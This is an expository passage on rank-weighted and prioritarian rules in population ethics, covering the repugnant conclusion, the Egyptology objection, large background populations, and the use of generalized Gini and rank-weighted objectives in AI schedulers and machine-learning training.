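The constant factor b comes from two conditions, each of which keeps part of separability. The first is that, if two outcomes have the same number of people, adding a person at least as well off as everyone else to both must not change the ranking of the outcomes. The weights, counted from the bottom, therefore stay the same when people are added at the top. The second is that adding a person at least as badly off as everyone else to both outcomes must not change their ranking, even if the outcomes differ in size. This person moves everyone else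 up one rank, so the ratio between the first and second weights must equal the ratio between the second and third, and so on.

A further condition, egalitarian equivalence, makes b less than 1. If x is better than y, there must be a level z such that arbitrarily large populations with everyone at z are worse than x but better than y. Critical-level rules violate this condition. For example, if x and y both have positive scores, a population with everyone at z eventually scores higher than both as it grows if z is above the critical level, and never scores higher than either if z is at or below it.

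Spears and Stefánsson show that this last condition, egalitarian equivalence, is enough to rule out the repugnant conclusion given some uncontroversial assumptions, without Asheim and Zuber's other new conditions. They also show that if a different condition replaces it, the same list implies the critical-level rule. Someone who is willing to accept the repugnant conclusion therefore has little reason to accept egalitarian equivalence.

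### Which unaffected people still matter

The first two conditions weaken the Egyptology objection. In the earlier example, a change raises Able from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker from 100 to 90. Unaffected people below both of them reduce both weights by the same factor, and unaffected people above both change neither weight, so only those ranked between Able and Baker affect the ratio of the two weights. If there are m of them, Able's weight is 1/b^(m+1) times Baker's. With b at 0.9 and f(w) = w, the change is an improvement if at least eight people are between 54 and 90, because the ratio then exceeds 2.5.

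Under rank-discounting, a government can ignore the ancient Egyptians if they were all worse off than everyone a policy affects. The generalized Gini rule is generally less permissive, since with odd-number weights the people better off than both Able and Baker also matter. But if a policy affects both the poorest and the richest people alive, many of the dead could fall between them in welfare, and rank-discounting does not let the government ignore those people.

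Rank-discounting gives less protection against the Egyptology objection when the choice concerns a birth, because the first condition applies only if the number of people stays the same. Suppose that the only other person who ever lives is an Egyptian, and that a child would be at 10. With b at 0.9 and c at 0, adding the child improves the outcome if the Egyptian was at 90 (from 81 to 81.9) but makes it worse if the Egyptian was at 110 (from 99 to 98.1). The child takes the lowest rank and so reduces the Egyptian's weight from 0.9 to 0.81. Parfit's original complaint about the average rule therefore also applies to rank-discounting.

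Asheim and Zuber reply that adding people with low but positive welfare can increase inequality. They also cite the philosopher Erik Carlson, who proved that if adding a life worth living never makes things worse, a weak form of the Pigou-Dalton condition leads to something like the repugnant conclusion. So anyone who cares about distribution and wants to avoid that conclusion must accept that adding a happy child sometimes makes things worse. It does not follow that an Egyptian's welfare should affect whether adding the child makes things worse, and under a critical-level rule with c above 0 it has no effect.

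The fall in weights has a harsher consequence if f(w) = w. The rule can then favour adding a miserable person over adding several people whose lives are worth living. Suppose one person is at 1,000, and we can add either one person at −100 or twenty people at 1. Adding the one person gives a score of 720. Adding the twenty gives only about 117, because it moves the best-off person from first place to twenty-first.

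Asheim and Zuber show that a concave f with an upper limit prevents the most extreme cases. For example, if f(w) = 1 − e^(−w/100), which never reaches 1, adding one person at −231 is always worse than adding any number of people with lives worth living. No prioritarian rule can guarantee anything like this without leading to the repugnant conclusion. This guarantee is an advantage of rank weights, but it requires the right f as well as falling weights.

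### Copying a population

Rank-discounting violates replication invariance because each person's weight depends on how many people are worse off. With b at 0.9 and f(w) = w, (3, 6) ranks above (4, 4), by 7.56 to 6.84. It still ranks higher with six copies of each person, but with seven copies the equal outcome does. Moving from the equal outcome to the unequal one gives each person in the better-off half two units and takes one unit from each person in the worse-off half, but with seven copies the better-off half's combined weight is less than half the worse-off half's.

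As we make more copies, the ranking approaches that of leximin, and the priority for the worst off becomes extreme. Suppose a hundred unaffected people rank between the worst-off person and everyone who is better off. Raising the worst-off person by one unit then outweighs a loss of 1,000 units to every person above the hundred, however many there are, provided they stay above. Without those hundred people, the same loss to one person would outweigh the gain. Rank-discounting thus limits how much large numbers of small benefits can count, but it does so by allowing the presence of unaffected people to reduce the weight of very large losses.

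Asheim and Zuber accept the failure of replication invariance. They argue that the condition is less appealing when population size can vary, and that their family of rules can escape both tyrannies only by giving it up. It seems reasonable that a twofold gain for the better-off half might be worth it in a village but not in a country, if we care about how many people are left behind. It is harder to defend letting copies of a wonderful world add up to a bad one. Suppose one person in a million has a life at −1 and everyone else is at 10,000. With a million people, the score is about 81,000. With 88 million, it is below zero, so this world ranks below one that contains a single life barely worth living.

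They also accept that anyone evaluating a policy of limited scope must take account of people it does not affect. These people include those in the far future, whose number depends on later governments' population policies. They also include the dead, if rankings are to stay the same as time passes.

### A function for each rank

Asheim and Zuber note that the mathematician Marcus Pivato has derived a more general family of rules. In the version closest to theirs, each rank has its own increasing function, as in the sum that follows from Ebert's condition, but the same functions apply to populations of every size. Rank-discounting is the case in which each function is b times the one before. Rules of this kind avoid the repugnant conclusion if, at some level above 0, the values of all the functions add up to a finite total. The weights therefore don't have to fall by a constant factor, but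 if they don't, unaffected people at the bottom can again affect which population the rule ranks higher.

Pivato also studies rules that treat people who never exist as if they were at 0, so adding a life worth living is always an improvement. An early example by the philosopher Theodore Sider covers everyone above 0, giving the best-off person a weight of b, the next b², and so on. It too avoids the repugnant conclusion, but with b at 0.9 it ranks (100, 50) above (75, 75), by 130.5 to 128.25. Pivato proves that no rule of this second kind can both avoid the repugnant conclusion and satisfy Pigou-Dalton. To avoid the conclusion, each further person at a low level must eventually add less, but Pigou-Dalton requires people further down the order to count for at least as much.

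Pivato's main worry about the first kind is excessive egalitarianism. Suppose b is 0.9, f(w) = w and c is 0, with one person at 99 and 300 people at 100. Raising the one person to 100 adds 0.9 to the score. Adding a trillion people at a million each adds less than a millionth, because they all rank above the first 301 and so get tiny weights. If b were closer to 1, the same thing would still happen, only in a larger population.

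### Repugnant conclusions with other people present

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, question the premise that some rules avoid the repugnant conclusion and others do not. The usual definition compares two populations when nobody else exists, but every real choice leaves some people unaffected, at least the dead. They argue that many more rules have equally repugnant implications once we allow for an unaffected population.

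Suppose ten unaffected people are at −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001, whose lives are barely worth living. Adding the ten gives an average of −0.5, and adding the 10,000 gives an average of about −0.01, so the average rule favours adding the 10,000. The total rule favours adding the ten people at 9, as does rank-discounting with b at 0.9.

Spears and Budolfson generalise this to any rule on which the effect of a fixed group fades as the number of people at some other welfare level grows, given one of two modest assumptions about equal populations. For some unaffected populations, each of these rules ranks adding many barely worthwhile lives and many terrible ones above adding excellent lives. The theorem covers total and average prioritarianism, and compromises that behave like the total in small populations and like the average in large ones.

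This theorem does not apply to rank-discounting, because the worst-off person always has at least a tenth of the total weight when b is 0.9. To include it, Spears and Budolfson extend the definition so that the tiny benefits can go to people who already exist. Suppose 63 people are at −10. We can add ten excellent lives at 100, or we can give each of the 63 a barely noticeable benefit of 0.1 and add ten lives of suffering at −9.9. Rank-discounting with b at 0.9 and c at 0 ranks the second option higher, at −89.06 against −89.11.

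A defender can reply that this complaint differs from Parfit's, because in his case nobody is worse off if the extra lives are not created, whereas here the small benefits go to people who are suffering. Spears and Budolfson answer that in both cases many tiny benefits outweigh excellent lives, and that the extended version is arguably worse because it also creates terrible lives. Their answer is persuasive about the ten new lives at −9.9, since concern for the 63 hardly explains why creating those lives is acceptable.

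Defenders of rank weights might also say that unaffected people can change how repugnant a choice is, since they already think such people can change which option is better. But choosing 10,000 barely worthwhile lives over ten good ones seems no less troubling when ten other people are badly off.

If every plausible rule has some implication of this kind, avoiding the repugnant conclusion cannot be a requirement for an acceptable rule, and much of the case for rank-discounting disappears. Spears and Budolfson quote a 2021 joint statement that says a theory can be minimally adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion. Asheim and Zuber are among its 29 authors. Rank-discounting may still be attractive for other reasons, such as its treatment of future generations.

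Spears and Budolfson add that rank-discounting, the critical-level rule and the total rule will recommend the same policies in practice if b is close to 1 and c is close to 0. But the closer b is to 1, the larger a population has to be before rank-discounting avoids the repugnant conclusion.

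## What happens when the unaffected population is very large

Most of the examples so far have had only one unaffected person. But if we count everyone who has ever lived, the people a choice doesn't affect usually far outnumber those it does. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when the background population is large enough, many non-separable rules give the same rankings as some additive rule. Shulman argued for this informally in *Population ethics and inaccessible populations* (2014), a blog post about people and animals beyond our reach.

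### Agreement in the limit

Tarsney and Thomas say that a rule converges with an additive rule if, whenever the additive rule ranks one option above another, the first rule does too once the background population is large enough. As that population grows, some feature of its make-up must stay fixed, such as its average welfare level or the share of people at each level.

The average rule is the simplest case. Suppose the N people in the background population have an average welfare level of 20, and we can add either ten people at 30 or one person at 50. Adding the ten raises the average by 100/(N + 10), and adding the one raises it by 30/(N + 1). When N is large, the two denominators are nearly equal, so the option with the larger numerator raises the average more. Each numerator is the sum of the new people's welfare levels after subtracting 20 from each, which is the score a critical-level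 rule with a critical level of 20 gives them. In this example, the two rules favor the same option whenever N is at least 3.

If the one person were instead at 119, the critical-level rule would still favour the ten, but only by 100 to 99. The average rule would agree only if the background population had more than 890 people. However large the population is, some pair of options will be close enough for the rules to disagree. We also cannot infer anything from convergence about options that the additive rule ranks equally.

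### From ranks to a priority function

We can use Buchak's importance function, I(p), to see why something similar happens to the generalized Gini rule. A person's weight is the value of I at the share of people at or above their rank, minus its value at the share above their rank. In a population of n people, those shares differ by 1/n, so for large n the weight is close to 1/n times the slope of I at the share of people who are better off.

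Let F(w) be the share of the background population at or below level w, so that 1 − F(w) is the share above it. If we leave out the factor 1/n, which is the same for everyone, a small gain to someone at level w has a weight of

I′(1 − F(w))

With I(p) = p², the weight is 2(1 − F(w)), which is 1.8 for someone at the 10th percentile, 1 at the median and 0.2 at the 90th percentile.

To value a larger gain, we add up the weights at all the levels a person passes through. The result is f(new level) − f(old level), where f has slope 2(1 − F(w)) at w. As w rises, fewer people are above it, so f rises more slowly, like a prioritarian's g. If Bob passes Ann in the order, the share of people above her changes by only 1/n, which barely changes her weight. We can therefore value each person's gain or loss separately and add up the results.

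Tarsney and Thomas prove this for a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from total welfare. The penalty is a fraction q of the pairwise-gap penalty that the generalized Gini rule with odd-number weights subtracts, so the weight at level w becomes

1 − q(2F(w) − 1)

When q is ½, the weight is 1.4 at the 10th percentile and 0.6 at the 90th. When q is 1, the formula is again 2(1 − F(w)). A more general theorem covers penalties that vary smoothly with the share of people at each level. The paper adds that the most obvious way of extending Buchak's veil argument to populations of different sizes leads to a rule that this theorem covers.

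The table shows how much the value of raising Able from 50 to 54 and lowering Baker from 100 to 90 still depends on the background population. It uses I(p) = p² and three possible distributions of the unaffected people.

| Below 50 | Between 54 and 90 | Above 100 | Value of Able's gain | Value of Baker's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | better |
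| 60% | 20% | 20% | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | worse |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 | 10 × 1.2 = 12 | worse |

This partly answers the Egyptology objection. If a million unaffected people are distributed as in the first row, Rick's level does not affect the result. About 300,000 people would have to move from between Able and Baker to below them both before the change made things worse. A government would therefore learn nothing useful from any single tomb. Once it knew the shape of f, it could evaluate policies as a prioritarian does, by looking only at the people each policy affects.

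But the shape of f depends entirely on the unaffected people. If historians found that the second row described the past better than the first, the government would have to stop helping Able at Baker's expense, although nothing about Able or Baker had changed. The rule still depends on how well off past people were in general, even though it no longer depends on any one Egyptian. A prioritarian's g does not change with such discoveries.

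A defender of rank weights might find this easier to accept than Rick's influence, since it is less strange to judge how badly off Able is by the lives of people in general than by the life of one stranger. The rule also provides a priority function without needing a zero or a unit of welfare, because changing the scale doesn't change anyone's percentile. But anyone who thinks the Egyptians have nothing to do with Able and Baker will still think so when there are a million of them.

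Parfit's original complaint about births also still applies. Suppose q is ½ and the background population is large. If everyone in that population is at 0, adding a child at any level above 0 makes things better. If everyone is at 100, the child's level must be above about 33 to make things better.

### Weights that level off and weights that keep shrinking

Some rank-dependent rules rank people from the worst off upwards and give each rank a weight that doesn't change from one population to another. How these rules behave in large populations depends on whether the weights level off above zero or keep shrinking towards zero.

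Suppose the k-th person from the bottom has a weight of 1 + 9/k². The first three weights are 10, 3.25 and 2, and later ones approach 1. If Able and Baker are the only people, the change adds 40 to the score for Able and subtracts 32.5 for Baker, so it is an improvement. If a hundred unaffected people are below them both, Able's and Baker's weights are within a thousandth of 1, and the change lowers the score by about 6.

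Tarsney and Thomas prove that rules of this kind converge with total utilitarianism, as long as nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off person in the background population. The worse off then get almost no priority, except for people near the very bottom, even though the weights were meant to give them priority. Because the rules also agree with total utilitarianism about adding people, they lead to a version of the repugnant conclusion.

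Under rank-discounting, the weights shrink towards zero, and the ratio of Able's weight to Baker's grows without limit as more unaffected people come between them. The rule therefore converges with critical-level leximin, where the critical level is the highest welfare level in the background population, rather than with any additive rule that satisfies Pareto. This result requires the background population to include welfare levels below, above and between those of the affected people.

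Tarsney and Thomas give a simple example in which N unaffected people are all at 100. We can add either two people at 99, or one at 98 and one at 1,000. The score for the first option minus the score for the second is

b − b² − 900b^(N+2)

The last term shrinks as N grows, so the rule eventually favors adding two people at 99 over adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. With b at 0.9, this happens once there are 86 unaffected people. One extra unit for the worse-off newcomer then counts for more than 901 extra units for the other.

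Now suppose we have chosen the two people at 99 and could also add a third at 99.9. Leaving the third person out is better by

0.1b³ − 100b^(N+3)

With b at 0.9, this is positive once there are 66 unaffected people. The third person would have an excellent life, but adding that person moves everyone at 100 up one rank, which reduces their weights.

Rank-discounting also implies what Tarsney and Thomas call the Snobbish Conclusion. In some circumstances, adding one person just below the best level in the background population makes things worse, and adding any number of people above that level can't make up for it. For example, with b at 0.9 and 109 unaffected people at 100, adding one person at 99.9 lowers the score no matter how many people at 1,000 are also added.

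Tarsney and Thomas say this "seems crazy". They could understand it on a view that opposes all births, but rank-discounting counts adding the person at 99.9 as an improvement if everyone else is at 99. The conclusion also can't be explained by the person lowering the average or increasing inequality, because it depends on how many slightly better lives already exist, whatever the rest of the population is like.

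Defenders can move b closer to 1, as they need to do anyway for a world of billions, so that the conclusion follows only when the unaffected population is larger. But even if b is only a billionth less than 1, about 30 billion unaffected people at level 100 would be enough to reproduce the example. That is fewer than a third of the people who have ever lived, though they were not all at one high level.

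*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) makes the related criticism that rank-discounting can give almost no weight to 99% of a single large population. The paper proposes rank-dependent rules that change with population size. This can keep the weights of the better off from becoming so small, but how much priority Able gets over Baker may then depend on how many people have ever lived.

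### How many individuals are unaffected

Fewer than ten billion people are alive today, and about 100 billion have ever lived. If animals have welfare too, the background population is much larger. For a cautious estimate, Tarsney and Thomas assume that 100 billion wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs went extinct, this gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

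There may also be life elsewhere. The universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life is common, at least 99% of it is beyond our influence. If the universe is infinite, we might expect non-additive rules to agree exactly with additive ones, but then it is unclear how to define an average or a percentile.

Whether these populations are large enough depends on the choice. Tarsney and Thomas consider a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future people from existing, roughly the number who would live if today's population continued for a billion years. They ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to make the catastrophe less likely. In their example, the 10¹⁰ present people each have a welfare level of 1, the future people would each have a level of 2, the background population averages 0, and the chance of catastrophe is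 one half.

Suppose we can lower that chance by one in a billion. Under the average rule with no background population, each present person should give up at most two billionths of a unit to do so. With a background population of 10¹³, the limit is four millionths, and with 10²⁰ it is 0.02, or 2% of their welfare. Under the total rule, the limit is 0.02 whatever the size of the background population. A background population a thousand times larger than the present generation therefore greatly raises the limit under the average rule, but leaves it far below the limit under the total rule when so many future lives are at stake.

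Giving simple animals less weight shrinks the background population. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests counting a mouse as a fiftieth of a person, which reduces the estimate for mammals to about 10¹⁶. Adjusting for both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex reduces it to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the number of living people. Tarsney and Thomas add that giving different animals unequal weights seems to conflict with impartiality.

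We could also leave animals out. Past humans outnumber living ones by more than ten to one, but Shulman thinks the ratio is probably below a hundred. That may not be large enough for choices that affect many generations. For smaller choices, most living people also belong to the background population. A donor's choice between spending a million dollars on malaria nets and spending it on preventing catastrophes will barely change how many people there are at each level of welfare in the near future. Different people may be born as a result, but under anonymity only the number at each level matters.

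A third possibility is to count only individuals we could in principle affect, which excludes those in the past and in distant galaxies. Like the restriction to living and future people, this can create conflict between decision-makers who accept the same rule. Tarsney and Thomas describe two average utilitarians who each count only people alive at or after their own decision. The first can create one person with welfare 0, who will die before the second decides, or one person with welfare −1, who will be born later. The second can then create three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

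If the first decision-maker creates the person at 0, the second will ignore that person and create the one person at 6, for an average of 3 from the first's point of view. If the first creates the person at −1, the second will create the three people at 5, which raises that average to 3.5. The first therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 and the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for the first and 5 for the second.

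The restriction also leaves many individuals in the background population. Most of our choices will barely affect how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, and by cautious estimates those animals will include 10¹² mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates.

### What we do not know about their lives

To apply these rules, we need to know how many unaffected individuals there are and how well off they are, and we know much less about their welfare than about their number. If most of them are small animals that die young, Tarsney and Thomas think average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. If most of them belong to advanced civilisations elsewhere, the average could be almost anything.

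Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* applies the convergence result to the question of whether human extinction would be bad. Many wild animals produce far more offspring than can survive, and some writers conclude from this that most animals have lives not worth living, but Mogensen regards the arguments as far from conclusive. If average welfare is negative, the average rule behaves like a critical-level rule with a negative critical level. The survival of humanity could then count as good even if future lives were, on average, slightly worse than not living at all. To find out whether this is so, we would need what Mogensen calls "exobiological speculations", for instance about whether other planets with complex animals also produce technological species.

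A background population of mostly animals would also affect how rank-dependent rules treat people. Suppose one individual in a million is human, and every human is better off than every animal. With q at ½, a human at the 10th percentile of humans and one at the 90th both have a weight of almost exactly 0.5, because nearly the whole population is below them both. The rule then gives almost no priority to worse-off humans over better-off ones. With I(p) = p², the human at the 10th percentile still has nine times the weight of the one at the 90th, but the median animal has a million times the weight of the median human.

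Defenders of rank weights can avoid this by leaving animals out of the reference group. Mogensen finds it very hard to believe that inequality between humans and animals matters morally. But Kagan argues that egalitarians can't exclude animals unless they think animals have a lower moral standing than humans. Even without animals, a q of ½ would have a similar but weaker effect if most living people are better off than most people who have ever lived.

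Anyone who can change the background population can also manipulate decision-makers whose choices depend on it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy is an average utilitarian, everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian, and the two galaxies can exchange only messages. To make us act like total utilitarians, the Andromedans could create an astronomical number of short-lived animals with welfare close to zero and send us the evidence. If we used I(p) = p² instead, they could make us give Able more priority over Baker by creating enough people at welfare levels between theirs. Nobody could influence a prioritarian in this way. Tarsney and Thomas do not think this is a strong reason to reject non-additive rules, since nearly every decision-maker can be exploited in some way.

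## AI systems and other decision-makers with a limited remit

A hospital, a benefits office or an AI system that schedules nurses' home visits has records of only a few people, and its choices affect only a few. It can compare its options under a separable rule without knowing about anyone else, but a rank-dependent rule also requires some information about the rest of the reference group.

### Ignoring people under uncertainty

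A scheduler can rarely predict exactly what its choices will lead to. For uncertain choices, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a condition called prospect separability, which requires that the ranking of the options not depend on the welfare levels of people who are sure to be unaffected. A person is sure to be unaffected if, in each possible state of the world, their welfare level is the same under every option. That level may differ from state to state, and the decision-maker need not know it.

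The argument for prospect separability is that it makes decisions tractable. Someone who is confident that a choice can't change the lives of the dead, or of people on distant planets, can leave them out of the calculation. The encyclopedia makes this argument for decision-makers in general, and it applies equally to an AI system because the condition doesn't depend on what kind of decision-maker is choosing. An outcome that is certain is a prospect with one possible result, so a rule can satisfy prospect separability only if it is also separable for outcomes. A rank-dependent rule that counts everyone isn't separable for outcomes, so it can't satisfy the condition.

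Separability for outcomes is necessary but not sufficient. Only two of the three prioritarian rules for risk discussed earlier satisfy the stronger condition. Ex post prioritarianism applies g before taking expected values, and ex ante prioritarianism applies it afterwards. Under both, a person who is sure to be unaffected adds the same amount to every option. The equal-level rule, which the encyclopedia calls expected equally distributed equivalent prioritarianism, fails because it turns the sum for each state back into a welfare level before averaging.

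This is why Anandi's treatment could depend on her neighbour Cecil's level. If she is at a and he is at c, their equal level with the square root as g is

((√a + √c) / 2)² = (a + c + 2√a√c) / 4

The standalone term c cancels when we compare treatments, but the last term multiplies Cecil's level by Anandi's. Treating the severe impairment gives Anandi 0.5 less expected welfare but 0.0346 more in the expected square root of her welfare. It is therefore better only if 2√c × 0.0346 is greater than 0.5, which means Cecil's level must be above about 52.

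With more unaffected people, the sum of their square roots replaces √c, so two people at 16 are enough for the rule to favour treating the severe impairment. In a town of thousands, the sum is so large that the rule nearly always gives the same result as ex post prioritarianism. The equal-level rule matched Anandi's interests when she was alone, but it loses this advantage in any setting where a real scheduler would work.

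Few people are sure to be unaffected by a widely used system, and many have a small chance of being affected. The ex post and ex ante rules require different information about these people. Suppose a coin toss will put a patient, Dana, at either 4 or 100, and the scheduler can give her 5 extra units only if she is at 4. On the ex post rule with the square root, this help is worth half of √9 − √4, or 0.5. On the ex ante rule, it is worth √54.5 − √52, or about 0.17. If the better outcome were 16 instead of 100, the ex post value would still be 0.5, but the ex ante value would rise to about 0.37. The ex ante rule thus requires the scheduler to know how Dana would fare in the outcome where it cannot help her. The ex post rule is better suited to a system with limited information, though it can go against Anandi's interests.

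### What each rule needs to know

Separability does not help identify who is affected. If the scheduler omits a patient whose visit it has cancelled, it will misjudge its options under either kind of rule. Both kinds also require information about how much each affected person gains or loses.

A prioritarian scheduler also needs people's absolute welfare levels, measured from a meaningful zero or in a fixed unit. Errors in these levels matter even when they are the same for everyone. Suppose a survey puts Ann's welfare at 4 and Bob's at 25. With the square root as g, a small gain to Ann counts 2.5 times as much as the same gain to Bob, so a small transfer is worthwhile even if Bob loses twice what Ann gains. If the survey understated everyone's welfare by 5, the true levels are 9 and 30. The ratio is then only 1.83, so the transfer makes things worse. The generalized Gini rule needs no zero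 point, so it gives the right answer despite this error.

A rank-dependent scheduler needs people's positions in a stated reference group, but not a record of everyone in it. A statistics office could publish a table of the welfare level at each percentile, and in a large population a person's percentile is enough to determine the weight of a small gain. Asheim and Zuber accept that rank-dependent rules require information about unaffected people, but one such table can supply it. Under rank-discounting, the scheduler would also need the number of people.

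The table can go out of date even if the lives of the scheduler's patients don't change. Suppose it puts Ann at the 40th percentile and Bob at the 60th, and the scheduler can give 4 units to Ann or 5 to Bob. With the importance function I(p) = p², their weights are 1.2 and 0.8, so helping Ann adds more (4.8 versus 4). Most other people then become better off, so Ann falls to the 10th percentile and Bob to the 20th. Their weights are now 1.8 and 1.6, so helping Bob adds more (8 versus 7.2). A scheduler with the old table would still help Ann. A prioritarian scheduler would not need an update, because Ann's and Bob's own welfare has not changed.

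Someone also has to choose the reference group for a rank-dependent rule. Two schedulers with the same data and weights can reach different decisions about Ann and Bob if one ranks them among its patients and the other among the whole country, because what is better for a small group can be worse for a larger one that contains it. Prioritarian schedulers with the same data can reach different decisions only if they use different functions g.

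Separability makes it easier to divide work. If two offices each have a fixed budget and affect only their own clients, each can maximise the sum of g(welfare) for its own clients, and together they will maximise the total for everyone. With rank weights, either office may change the ranks of the other's clients, so each may need to know what the other is doing. The problem is small when both offices affect only a tiny share of the reference group, because their choices then barely change anyone's percentile.

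Which rule is easier to apply therefore depends on what the system can measure. It may be easier to tell that someone is among the worst-off tenth of a country than to say how far their life is above a neutral one. Rank weights might be easier to use for a system with a recent national survey. A system that has good information about its own clients, but no reliable information about anyone else, would do better with a separable rule. These comparisons follow from the formulas, but how accurately a real system could measure levels or percentiles is an empirical question.

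### Scoring people in batches

Machine-learning systems usually process their training data in small random batches, which can distort rank-weighted scores even when the data include everyone in the reference group. Suppose four people are at welfare levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and I(p) = p². The weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the group scores 0.875. If we score two people at a time, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the six possible pairs score 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.25. Their average is about 1.083, which overstates the group's score.

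| People in each batch | Average rank-weighted score | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.037 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.037 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 1.037 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.037 |

A batch of one contains no inequality, so its score is that person's level. In a very large population, batches of two capture on average half of the penalty for inequality, batches of ten capture 90%, and batches of 100 capture 99%. The average of the square roots is the same for every batch size, because each person's contribution does not depend on who else is in the batch.

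The error can change which option looks better. If everyone were at 1, the group would score 1 whatever the batch size. The unequal group scores 0.875 as a whole, which is worse, but 1.083 when scored in pairs, which makes it look better. Averaging over pairs is equivalent to using weights in the ratio 9 : 7 : 5 : 3 instead of 7 : 5 : 3 : 1. A system trained this way would still give priority to the worse off, but less than its designers intended.

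*Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem for prediction errors. It considers training objectives that sort a model's errors by size and give the largest ones the most weight. One such objective is the expected value of the larger of two randomly drawn errors. Its counterpart for welfare is the score with I(p) = p², which equals the expected value of the lower of two people's welfare levels, drawn at random with replacement.

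Mehta and colleagues point out that with a batch of one example, the usual training method minimises the ordinary average whatever weights the designers chose. They also prove a limit on how far using batches can move the method from its intended objective, and this limit shrinks as the batch covers more of the data and as the weights become more equal. Their paper is about errors on training examples, but the result carries over to welfare levels because the formula is the same.

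*SOREL* (2024), which presents another training method for these objectives, states that a batch smaller than the full dataset can't provide an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to adjust the model. This is true of rank weights in general, but not of the weights in our example. If we give 7/8 of the weight to the lower person in each pair and 1/8 to the higher, the average over all pairs is exactly 0.875. To find these corrected weights, a system needs to know the group's size but not how well off people outside the pair are. The correction works because the original weights fall in equal steps from one rank to the next. Other weights need larger batches, and some need the whole group.

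*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general solution, an algorithm called Prospect that keeps a table of the latest known error for every training example and calculates the weights from it. Prospect updates one entry at each step, so most entries are slightly out of date, but Mehta and colleagues prove that the discrepancies vanish as training continues. The proof assumes convex errors, which rules out most neural networks. In their experiments, Prospect could reach a solution two to three times faster than standard methods.

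This table serves the same purpose as the table of percentiles, but it must contain an entry for everyone in the reference group. That is feasible for a fixed dataset, but not for all the people who have ever lived. An alternative is to use a sample large enough to keep the error small. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) proves that, for objectives of this kind, the adjustments calculated from a sample approach the correct ones as the sample grows.

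The equal-level rule also has this problem, even though it ranks outcomes the same way as a separable sum when there is no uncertainty. With the square root as g, the equal level of the four people is 1.07, but the average over pairs is 1.22. A system can avoid the error by averaging the square roots over all its batches before converting the result into a level.

### Rank weights in machine learning

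Machine-learning researchers were using the generalized Gini rule well before these questions arose for large language models. *Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a system that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. In the main application, the system controls an electric battery to keep some cells from wearing out much faster than others. The reference group is the battery's cells, and the most worn cell gets the most weight.

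*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) extended the approach to systems that learn sequences of actions by trial and error. In three simulations, the reference groups were two animal species, the four roads at a junction and 16 computers sharing a network. Systems trained on the generalized Gini score scored higher on it than systems trained on the plain average, and distributed benefits more evenly. In the conservation simulation, the densities of sea otters and abalone were much closer, but their combined density was lower.

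Siddique and colleagues require a fair rule to satisfy three conditions that correspond to Pareto, anonymity and Pigou-Dalton. Prioritarian rules also satisfy all three, so these conditions are no reason to prefer rank weights. Siddique and colleagues choose the generalized Gini rule because it is simple and general and its properties are well understood.

In recommendation systems, the reference group can be much larger. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, used data with up to 15,000 users and items, such as films and songs. They ranked users by how well the recommendations suited them and, separately, ranked items by how often users would see them. If a change affects only two users, the satisfaction of the thousands of other users can determine whether it is an improvement. This follows from the formula rather than from their experiments.

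Do and Usunier give a practical argument for rank weights. They call a set of recommendations efficient if no alternative raises the combined level of the worst-off users or items, for some size of group, without lowering it for another size. Designers can reach every efficient set by varying the rank weights, but an earlier method that adds up powers of people's levels can't reach all of them. Rank weights therefore give designers more choice, but that is no reason to think that an unaffected user should influence a choice between two other users.

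In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) instead adopt separability as one of their conditions, under the name "independence of unconcerned agents". They study systems that predict outcomes such as salaries, and they measure how much each person benefits from a prediction compared with what that person deserves. Separability leads them to average a concave power of each person's benefit, as a prioritarian would, over the people the system makes decisions about. They then train the system to be as accurate as possible while keeping this average above a chosen minimum, and accuracy falls as that minimum rises.

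This score is an average of separate contributions, so a random sample estimates it without the bias that affects rank weights. Who is in the data still determines whose benefits the system protects, but including one person doesn't change the weight of anyone else's benefit.

### Averages over time

A system that acts many times can apply a welfare rule to each result and average the scores, or it can average each person's results and apply the rule to those averages. Suppose a traffic light alternates between two results, giving two roads welfare levels of 80 and 20 and then 20 and 80. If the rule gives a weight of 3/4 to the worse-off road and 1/4 to the better-off road, each result scores 35, so the average score is 35. But each road's average level is 50, so applying the rule to the averages gives 50.

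*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalized Gini rule with a system's objectives as the reference group, and argues that only the second method guarantees fairness. The claim is reasonable for a junction that serves the same roads every day, because a road's good hours can offset its bad ones. It is less convincing when the system acts once. If a coin toss will put Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse, each has an expected level of 50, but neither will end up there.

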